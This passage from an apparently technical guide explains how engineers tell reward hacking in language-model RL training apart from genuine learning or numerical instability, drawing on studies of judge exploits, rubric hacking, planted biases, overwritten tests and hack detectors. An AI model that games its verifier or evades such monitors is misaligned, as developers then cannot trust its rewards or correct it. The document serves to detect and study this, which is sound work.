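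Of the restarted groups, 26.8% had only passes or only failures, compared with 51.3% of groups in the ordinary run and 54.2% of groups of fresh attempts in the same run as the restarts. The method mostly saved time. On software repair tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% after 173 hours with the method and 42.6% after 268 hours of ordinary training. Each method had one training run, and each checkpoint was evaluated repeatedly.

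### Why some prompts sink towards zero

Training can also lower a prompt's pass rate when the policy rarely finds the right approach. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. A familiar tool usually works, but sometimes it has permanently stopped working and the policy should switch to another. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training also cut the base model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

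Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a rare kind of correct answer. If the total pass rate is μ, and the rare correct answers make up τ of all responses, the probability for a group of N rollouts is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance of drawing no rare correct answer. The other two subtract the groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, since those produce no update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Medium-sized groups are worst because they usually produce an update but often miss the rare answers. The update then tends to shift probability towards the correct answers that did appear.

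Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B show a similar pattern. The base model's pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks averaged 70.5%. After GRPO, it was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Giving less weight to groups with many passes raised the result for groups of 8 to 70.3%. Large-k success also fell in mazes with only one correct path each. The policy can't have lost alternative solutions there, so its pass rate must have fallen towards zero on some mazes.

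A wider split lowers pass@k even if the mean stays the same, because extra attempts help most on prompts that the policy sometimes solves. Pass@8 is 90% in run A, where every prompt has a pass rate of 25%, but 25% in run B, where a quarter of the prompts always pass and the rest never do. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) express pass@k in terms of the mean and variance of pass rates across prompts. They found that pass@k can fall quickly while pass@1 improves, even in supervised fine-tuning, which has no verifier to exploit.

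Whether pass rates rise or fall therefore helps to interpret a split. In ordinary sharpening, prompts with pass rates near 0 stay there, and others may join them. An exploit that works on every prompt would move prompts out of the group near 0 and raise pass@k measured with the same leaky verifier.

### Splits worth investigating

Graded scores should be compared within a single prompt, since scores pooled from many prompts can form two clusters simply because some prompts are harder. Suppose the reward is the share of 20 tests passed, and the rollouts for one problem score either around 0.4 or exactly 1. Differences in prompt difficulty can't explain that gap, but the lower-scoring rollouts might all be missing the same insight. If the gap is the same size on every prompt, a fixed part of the reward is probably responsible, such as the bonus word in Prime Intellect's experiments. Scores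 from a reward model or LLM judge can also cluster because of quirks in the scorer.

A cluster that appears suddenly is hard to detect in training batches because the mix of prompts varies by chance. If a fifth of all prompts normally pass 16/16, a batch of 32 will contain 2 to 11 of them on most steps. Evaluating the same few hundred prompts every ten steps or so avoids this problem. In the earlier example of prompts that learn at different speeds, the variance took 50 steps to reach the threshold, so a large new cluster that appears between two such evaluations suggests that something affected many prompts at once.

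**The rollouts in a cluster may share a feature of the text**, such as a heading, a print statement or a particular phrase. Engineers should compare rollouts with and without the feature on the same prompt, because a feature that is common on easy problems will correlate with success even if it has no effect. With hundreds of candidate features, some will match the cluster by chance, so it is safer to pick the feature using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. The feature may still be a legitimate part of solving the problem, like the Python code in Qwen2.5-Math's better answers.

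Prompts may seem to flip from a pass rate near 0 to one near 1 only because the engineer measured them too rarely to see the values in between. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the policy saw each prompt about once every 16 steps. At the growth rate fitted to Prime Intellect's data on the word "midnight", a behaviour can go from 14% to 86% in 16 steps.

Even when many prompts really do flip together, the cause can be one genuine skill. At the rarity levels Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used for their main comparison, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch tools on none of the nine tested rules, 53 learned to do so on all nine, and 19 on some but not all. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule for which the policy had never tried the right tool during training. The policy had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure.

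The researchers could predict which runs would take off by estimating, from the base model, how many groups would contain a successful switch. About 35 such groups gave even odds of take-off, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. Whether a model learns an exploit should depend on the same kind of count. In the LeetCode environment with overwritable tests, the base model's 0.09% rate of attempted hacks implies about 46 attempts over 200 steps of 256 rollouts, nearly all in separate groups. Take-off is likely at that count, although the threshold changes with the training recipe and some early attempts may have failed.

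Token limits can also make a prompt's pass rate jump from near 0 to a high value. A response that runs out of tokens earns 0 however good its reasoning is, so the pass rate can jump when the policy learns to write less. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. A fall in response length at the same time as the jump would support this explanation.

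If neither a shared skill nor response length explains the flips, the engineer should check whether the hardest prompts flipped too. Tasks that turn out to be impossible are especially useful, because any pass on them must come from an exploit or a verifier error.

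## What does a cluster of very high scores from a reward model or an AI judge mean?

With 0/1 rewards, no rollout can stand out above the other passes. A reward model can produce such outliers, because its scores usually have no upper limit. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Under the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

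1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 5 and 4.

An LLM judge uses a shorter scale. It may grade the response from 1 to 5, or check it against each criterion in a rubric and add up the weights of the criteria it meets.

Reward models and AI judges are least reliable on responses unlike those they learned from, and training moves the policy towards such responses whenever they score well. If the policy finds a kind of response that the scorer overrates, those rollouts score above the rest, but they form a visible second cluster only if the gap is large enough. For example, if half of the rollouts are of this kind and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the histogram has two peaks only if the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

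### Over-optimisation and heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) set up what became the standard experiment on this problem. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, and its rankings of response pairs are used to train a smaller proxy reward model. The researchers then train a policy on the proxy and track both scores. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result, optimising the proxy beyond a certain point lowers the gold score.

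*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with a proxy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, and this was worse when 25% of the training pairs were ranked wrongly. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model helped, but larger penalties also held back real improvement.

How sharply the two scores separate depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses that score 6 then have an average quality of 3, so on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Now suppose that the proxy also adds 10 points by mistake to one response in 10,000. Without these mistakes, only about one response in 100 million would score above 8. Nearly every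 response above 8 therefore got there by mistake, and its quality is hardly better than average. The responses with the extra points form a separate cluster around 10.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Heavy tails weaken the KL penalty, because a policy can use a rare response more often while staying close to the starting model overall. Raising the share of such a response from one in a million to 1% of rollouts adds a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the scorer overrates the response by 1,000 points, the mean score rises by 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward under such a penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so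 this is a risk rather than a known property of current reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a policy can also adopt a smaller exploit, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the overall divergence, so watching the outputs alone may not reveal it.

Some LLM judges make a similar extreme error by accepting near-empty answers, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) documented in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Knowing that a judge has such a flaw isn't enough to predict whether a policy will find it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In every main run where any kind took over, the one with the highest product did so first. Takeovers happened only on hard problems, where few honest attempts earned reward. The researchers had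 taught the policy to write these answers occasionally before training, since it almost never did so by itself. In a run like this, the top cluster would consist of very short responses, so checking response length is an easy test.

### Clusters with harmless causes

Reward models are especially prone to the false clusters that come from pooling scores across prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, adding the same number to every score on one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so training gives a reward model no direct reason to put different prompts on a common level. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the difference in level, as in this made-up example:

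| Prompt | Scores of four rollouts | Mean | Scores minus the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, honest responses | 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.2, 0, +0.1, +0.1 |
| B, honest responses | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| C, one rollout uses an exploit | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, +3.0 |
| C later, all rollouts use it | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |

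The raw scores for prompts A and B form clusters at 5 and 1, which merge after the subtraction. The exploit on prompt C still stands out while only one rollout uses it. Once all four do, the subtraction hides it, because the exploit's score has become the prompt's average. Engineers can avoid this by subtracting the base model's mean score on the same prompt, since that mean doesn't change during training. If it is 1.0 for prompt C, the later rollouts score about 4 points above it. Real improvement would also raise the scores, so the engineer still has to read some of the responses.

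Mixed task types can leave two clusters even after the subtraction. If half the batch is mathematics with 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of 50%, the adjusted rewards on those prompts are −0.5 and +0.5, whatever the reward model's scores are on the other half. A run with a single reward model can also mix tasks. Miao's team trained on roughly equal numbers of prompts testing helpfulness and prompts testing whether the model avoids harm, and found more hacking on the second kind. Plotting each task type separately solves this.

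An AI judge's grading habits can also create clusters. If a judge gives most good answers a 5, most others a 3 and almost never a 4, the grades have two peaks. A rubric can do the same if one criterion has a large weight, such as 40% of the total, because responses that meet it may score well above those that don't. To test for either cause, an engineer can have the judge grade the base model's responses before training. Clusters that already appear there probably come from the judge or the rubric, although the base model may also use an exploit occasionally.

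### A weak judge and a strong one

Hacking a rubric may not produce a cluster. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. One LLM judge supplied the reward by checking each criterion in a rubric. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses for comparison but did not affect training. For each subject, the team trained with a weak judge and with a strong one.

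| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly refused | 6.8% / 4.4% | 3.2% / 2.4% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% / from 63% to 75% | stayed at 15–21% / 19–28% |

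Both judges wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly refused, and GPT-4o-mini did so by a wide margin in science. Wrongly credited criteria let a policy earn reward for content it hasn't written.

With the weak judge, training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off, because the judge was accepting criteria that the policy had not met (last row of the table). Every 25 steps, the team checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. By the end of the medical run, all three panel members rejected about two thirds of them. The true error rate is probably higher, because the team counted only unanimous rejections.

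The policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain since the start of training. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The training reward under the weak judge gave no sign of the step-200 peak and was highest at or near the end of the run.

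In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response supplied only some of the things a criterion asked for. In about 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in the rest it accepted content that was only loosely related. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so one wrong credit of average weight adds about 0.04 to the score. Hundreds of exploits this small would probably shift the whole histogram toward higher scores without splitting it into two clusters.

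A better judge reduced this problem, but the rubric was still open to exploitation. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors and unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as a likely but unproven explanation, and each result comes from a single training run.

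They also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, they sampled ten responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, it stopped improving midway through training, while the reward was still climbing.

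Two later proposals try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at every step. On benchmarks outside the training data, this raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

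### Planting a bias and looking for it

Larger, simpler exploits are more likely to split the scores into two clusters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, planted one such exploit in each of its runs. The reward was an ordinary LLM judge's score, plus 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature: particular words, a particular layout, a blessing or praise for the response itself. The ordinary judge's score alone was the measure of true quality. If half of the responses had the feature and quality were the same with and without it, the combined score would have two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the ordinary scores was below 0.25.

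The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions, with each of the four biases. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The team defined its onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature were both above their own thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. The choice of thresholds sometimes made a large difference. For the layout bias, it moved the onset from step 301 to as late as step 443.

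Features associated with good answers took over sooner. The team compared how common each feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. In the three runs where the feature was clearly more common in poor responses, hacking began at step 301 or later, while in the other three it began by step 116. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' results on rare phrases, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

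A model can improve somewhat even when its cluster of high scores comes from an exploit. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Two of the three models that learned to hack scored slightly higher, at 43.2 and 44.4, and the third scored 36.1. The model trained without any planted bias scored 47.4.

The researchers also built a detector, an LLM agent that reads the training logs. The logs it reads include the step, prompt, response, score and rubric, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares responses from early and late in the run, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply. If no explanation holds up, it raises no alarm.

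On the six runs that hacked, this detector dated the onset more accurately than the alternatives. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, could often tell that hacking was present but dated the onset too early or too late, and its errors were substantially larger than the detector's when both used the same underlying model. A monitor that read only the policy's reasoning, one step at a time, missed three of the six runs. The detector's advantage came from comparing texts across training, which isn't possible with a score histogram. Since the test included only runs that hacked, it doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many.

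### Looking inside the reward model

Another way to find exploits is to look for responses with unusual internal representations in the reward model. A response's representation is the list of numbers the model computes for it before producing the score. Two responses can have the same score but very different representations.

*InfoRM* changes how the reward model learns that representation. Its training objective rewards the model for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalises it for keeping any other information about the text. In plots of the resulting space, most responses that a policy gave after reinforcement learning lay near those it gave before. The responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised mostly lay far away. These labels covered excessive caution, answers that missed the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text.

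The Cluster Separation Index turns this pattern into a number, in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's responses into clusters within this space, using an algorithm that looks for densely packed points.
2. For each cluster, measure the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the policy before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

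If 200 ordinary responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 200 × 0.5 = 100. If 10 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 12, the index rises to 190 × 0.5 + 10 × 12 = 215, so an exploit in 5% of the responses more than doubles it. Because the index is a sum, its values are comparable between steps only if each step uses the same number of responses.

When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared, and stayed high. Jumps in the index also coincided with outliers on the 16 datasets the team checked. The paper proposes stopping a run when the change in the index is more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. If the index normally moves by 5 between evaluations, the jump from 100 to 215 would trigger a stop.

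The method doesn't carry over to ordinary reward models, where outliers often turned out to be normal responses, so an engineer would have to train an *InfoRM* model as a monitor even if another reward model supplied the reward. The index also reacts with some delay, and computing it requires generating responses on test data.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. It measures how far each response lies from the average response before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. If ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a value at least that large. The test flags a response when this probability is below 1%, which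 in two dimensions means a distance above about 3.03. The warning signal is the share of flagged responses, and the baseline is about 1%, the share of ordinary responses that should exceed the cutoff by chance.

Across four models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked formed a separate group, far from the normal ones. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The two clusters therefore appear in distance from ordinary responses, but not necessarily in score. A simpler measure of distance did not separate the groups.

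The evidence covers a narrow range of exploits, because GPT-4 checked for only three familiar kinds of bad response, all of which read quite differently from an ordinary answer. In the weak-judge runs, the medical answers covered only part of a criterion and might not show up as outliers. A policy that learns a new way of solving problems could produce outliers without hacking, much as a new skill can produce a jump in reward. The 2025 paper also uses the distance as a penalty during training, which improved the responses. But once the policy is rewarded for staying close to ordinary responses, a low share of flagged responses is weaker evidence that it isn't hacking.

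*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a method for detecting hacks without assuming that they look unusual. The method trains one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. During the real training run, the auditor reduces the reward for responses it judges likely to be exploits. The exploits it can detect depend on those the first model finds, so it could still miss one that appears only late in a long run.

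## Which sudden changes come from the training procedure rather than the model's behaviour?

A reward curve can jump or crash for reasons unrelated to how the policy approaches its task. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights can compute different probabilities for the same policy, and this mismatch can ruin a model within a few dozen steps. Changing a setting or the mix of problems can also shift the average reward while the policy stays the same.

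### Two copies of the policy

Most training systems keep two copies of the policy. An inference engine built for speed uses one to generate the rollouts, and a separate training program uses the other to compute the updates. The update formula assumes that the training copy generated the rollouts.

If one copy of the model samples the tokens and another copy trains on them, each token needs a correction called the importance ratio, which is its probability under the training copy divided by its probability under the sampling copy. For example, suppose the sampling copy gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training copy gives it 0.40. The token appears more often than the training copy would write it, so the correction multiplies its contribution to the training update by 0.8.

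Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, split the ratio into two factors:

(training copy, old weights ÷ sampling copy, old weights) × (training copy, new weights ÷ training copy, old weights)

The left factor differs from 1 because the two programs round numbers differently. The right factor differs from 1 when the weights have changed since the sampling copy generated the rollouts, as happens in asynchronous systems, where sampling continues during training. GRPO's clipped ratio includes only the right factor, so an ordinary GRPO run doesn't correct for the rounding differences.

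### How a small mismatch grows

Many training runs use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, covers a smaller range but rounds more finely, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch between training and inference mainly to BF16's coarser rounding.

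These errors multiply along a response and reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give an equally precise update. If each token's log ratio has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size for responses of T tokens is e^(−Tσ²) times the actual number of rollouts. With σ = 0.02, that factor is 67% at 1,000 tokens and 30% at 3,000, so 16 rollouts of 3,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about five.

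A few rollouts with large ratios then dominate the update. A rollout with a ratio of 5 moves the weights five times as far as its reward alone would, so the size and direction of the updates vary widely from step to step. Engineers therefore cap the ratio, often at between 2 and 5, or apply it token by token. Both methods reduce the noise but leave some bias.

Leaving out the ratio also creates an unwanted push on the training copy. If every possible next token has the same advantage, the pushes on those tokens should cancel out, but without the ratio they do so only if the training copy generated the tokens. Otherwise a net push remains, which drives the training copy away from the sampling copy at points in a response where failure is likely.

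To measure the effects of this mismatch, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on puzzles that ask for an expression equal to a target number. In some runs the sampling copy used 8-bit numbers, and in others it kept its initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training with matching sampling and training copies.

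| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampling copy | Accuracy, outdated sampling copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the leftover push | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The rounding error stayed at about 2% per token, while the error from outdated weights grew about a hundredfold. Each biased update moved the training copy further from the sampling copy, which made the next update more biased.

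The ratio itself stops working once the copies are far apart. With Qwen3-1.7B and an outdated sampling copy, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11. Until then, the policy differed from one trained with matching copies by about as much as two such policies differ from each other. By step 30 the difference was 152 times as large. Refreshing the sampling copy whenever the effective sample size fell below one half prevented collapses that capping alone did not prevent.

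### Collapses in longer runs

Qi and colleagues designed a test on which a run should score nearly 100% without reward hacking. They kept 1,460 problems from a competition mathematics dataset that their 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. With BF16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Correcting each token with a capped ratio raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but accuracy still collapsed. Correcting whole responses instead kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached 95%.

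With FP16 in both copies, accuracy on the training problems reached 99%. The FP16 run also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 run, so the gain extended beyond the training problems. The number format caused the climb to 99%, though the curve could look like an exploit next to those of the collapsed runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that FP16 solves the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and training reward and validation accuracy collapsed around step 300 with either format. The average response had suddenly lengthened around step 110, from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000. They prove an upper limit on the error in the update that grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold.

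Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate in stages after the surge in length, which kept both the 4B model and an 8B model stable. A constant learning rate ten times lower also avoided the collapse. That run climbed slowly and then surged around step 1,500, which they don't explain. On a dashboard, this surge would look much like a model rapidly learning an exploit.

Li, Zhou and Lan found a constant rounding error, while Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow late in training. These findings may not conflict, because the runs with the constant error stopped at step 40.

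In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the training and sampling copies can also select different weights. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes making the training copy reuse the sampling copy's selection. When Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model, they still needed the importance ratio. Without it, training collapsed quickly and the policy's randomness dropped sharply. When they made several updates from each batch, both reusing the selection and clipping became necessary.

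Researchers still disagree about whether the ratio is essential. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that stability comes from limiting the update, which fits the success of lower learning rates. In the Qwen team's test, the run that collapsed without the ratio also had no clipping to limit its updates.

In the compute-scaling study by Khatri and colleagues, the baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Switching the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, to 32-bit numbers kept training stable to about 6,000 GPU-hours. It also raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a rise of more than four times their margin of error for the ceiling. In their final recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. An engineer comparing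 the ceilings of two runs therefore needs to check that both used the same precision and recipe.

### Changes in what the curve measures

Some jumps come from a change in measurement. Qi and colleagues tested one model on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, and it scored 50.4% with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 62.4% with a limit of 32,000. Raising the limit during a run could therefore add 12 points at once without any learning. Changing the number format moved the score by only about one point at either limit.

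WalkingLabs also advises engineers to keep the sampling temperature, prompt template, tool permissions and time-outs fixed between evaluations. The same advice applies to the answer parser, the code that finds the final answer in a response. A parser that starts to accept answers outside the expected box would raise reward at once. Engineers can test for this by grading the same saved rollouts with the old and new parsers.

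A second pass over the training prompts can also change the average reward if the recipe drops easy prompts, as Khatri and colleagues' recipe does. If the average is 0.50 and a fifth of the prompts pass 95% of the time, dropping them lowers the average to (0.50 − 0.2 × 0.95)/0.8 = 0.39, although the policy hasn't changed. With about 52,000 prompts and 48 per step, the second pass would begin near step 1,080, so if the curve changes suddenly there, the data order is the first thing to suspect.

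Overfitting can also raise training reward on the second pass. But repetition doesn't seem to trigger collapse. Zhang and colleagues cut their dataset to 2.5% of its original size, so that each pass took about five steps, and the policy still improved for 300 steps.

Asynchronous sampling can distort the average pass rate when the system sets long responses aside to finish later. Suppose 40% of responses are short and pass 70% of the time, while the long ones pass 30% of the time. The true average is 46%, but a batch of only short responses would show 70%, and the curve would fall as the long responses arrived. Li, Zhou and Lan list such deferral, along with filtering responses by reward, among the sources of mismatch, because the contents of a batch then depend on the outcomes. Their remedy is to choose each batch without regard to outcomes.

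### Telling a breakdown from an exploit

The direction of a sudden change in training reward is a good first clue to its cause. A numerical breakdown damages the policy, so training reward and performance on the intended task usually fall together, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' runs, whereas an exploit raises the training reward. A sudden fall therefore suggests a breakdown, and a sudden rise suggests an exploit or genuine learning, though a change in measurement could cause either.

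According to WalkingLabs, a collapse usually shows up in the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens and the policy's randomness before it shows up in reward. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a 2025 guide by the practitioner Chris von Csefalvay, gives two rough warning signs, which are a ratio between new and old probabilities that regularly leaves the range from 0.5 to 2, and clipping that affects more than 30% of tokens.

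The gap between the two copies when their weights are identical is a more specific sign that the training procedure is the cause. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, this gap grew before every collapse. There is no obvious reason why an exploit would widen the gap, unless the exploit also makes responses longer.

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of responses cut off at the token limit is also a warning sign that a run may break down. At their usual batch size, runs typically broke down when this share reached 10–15%, and they didn't recover without intervention. Von Csefalvay's guide treats a share above 20% as high, but that threshold would have been too late for those runs.

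The text of the rollouts can also help distinguish a training failure from an exploit. A policy damaged by bad updates should write garbled or repetitive text on most prompts. Exploits, such as the code that overwrote the tests in the LeetCode experiments, are often coherent because the verifier has to accept them.

If these signs leave the cause unclear, engineers can evaluate checkpoints from before and after the change on the same prompts with identical settings. If the difference disappears, the measurement caused the change. If it remains, they can restart from the earlier checkpoint with higher precision or a fresher sampling copy. A breakdown caused by mismatch between the sampling copy and the model being trained should then disappear or come later, whereas an exploit already spreading at that checkpoint should return.

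### Where these signs fail

Broken text can still be reward hacking if the judge accepts it. The policy that learned to write little but "Thought Process:" seemed to have collapsed, but those outputs received reward from a lenient judge.

A surge in response length is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a warning of numerical collapse, whereas von Csefalvay calls generation length one of the earliest indicators of reward hacking. Responses can also get longer as a normal part of learning to reason, so engineers have to read the extra text.

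Repeating a run with another random seed is a weak test of whether a sudden change comes from the training procedure or from reward hacking. An instability may disappear in the new run, but so may an exploit, because the onset of hacking varies widely between runs of the same recipe. Lowering the learning rate is also a weak test, because it prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but should also slow the spread of an exploit.

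Restarting a run from an earlier checkpoint does not reliably show whether a sudden change came from unstable training or from an exploit. Khatri and colleagues saw sudden drops in several runs that used GSPO, an algorithm that applies the importance ratio to whole responses. Restarting from a stable checkpoint stabilised the 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger model became unstable again after repeated restarts, and they found no bug. A problem that recurs after a restart may therefore be an instability, and an exploit may not recur if the policy found it by chance after the checkpoint.

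A sudden drop in reward can also be a sign of earlier hacking. If an engineer closes a loophole during a run, the reward of a policy that relied on it will drop suddenly, as it would in a numerical collapse. Engineers should record every change to the verifier alongside the reward curve so that they can tell the two causes apart.

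## What does independent grading reveal that training reward hides?

Restarting a run or checking its token probabilities can show whether a sudden change in reward came from the training procedure, but not whether the accepted responses do the task. Checking that requires a second grader that is not used in training, such as a larger set of tests, an exact check of the answer, or a person who reads the responses. The access-control experiments used an exact grader for this, and the rubric experiments used a panel of three models.

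### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

When some other score turns out lower than the training reward, engineers often speak of "the gap". The word can refer to three different things:

- The overfitting gap is the training verifier's pass rate on training prompts minus its pass rate on held-out prompts.
- The grader gap is the training verifier's pass rate minus a stricter grader's pass rate on the same rollouts.
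- The transfer gap is the strict score on held-out prompts like those in training minus the strict score on an outside benchmark.

The table shows three made-up runs. In each, the policy starts at 0.30 on every measurement, and the outside benchmark is as hard as the training tasks.

| | Policy memorises training problems | Policy uses a hack that works on every prompt | Policy learns a narrow skill |
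| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training prompts, training verifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Held-out prompts, training verifier | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same held-out rollouts, strict grader | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Outside benchmark, strict grader | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Overfitting gap | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader gap | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Transfer gap | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first four rows change one thing at a time, first the prompts, then the grader, then the tasks. The training reward is 0.80 in all three runs, so it can't distinguish them.

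The hack in the middle column leaves the overfitting gap at zero because the training verifier accepts it on new problems too. A validation curve scored by the training verifier can therefore reveal only hacks tied to particular training problems, such as memorising the expected outputs of one problem's hidden tests.

Real benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the transfer gap is more meaningful as a difference in gains. In Zhang's experiment, models trained on MBPP problems and scored with stricter tests gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, another set of Python problems. The transfer gap was therefore about one point.

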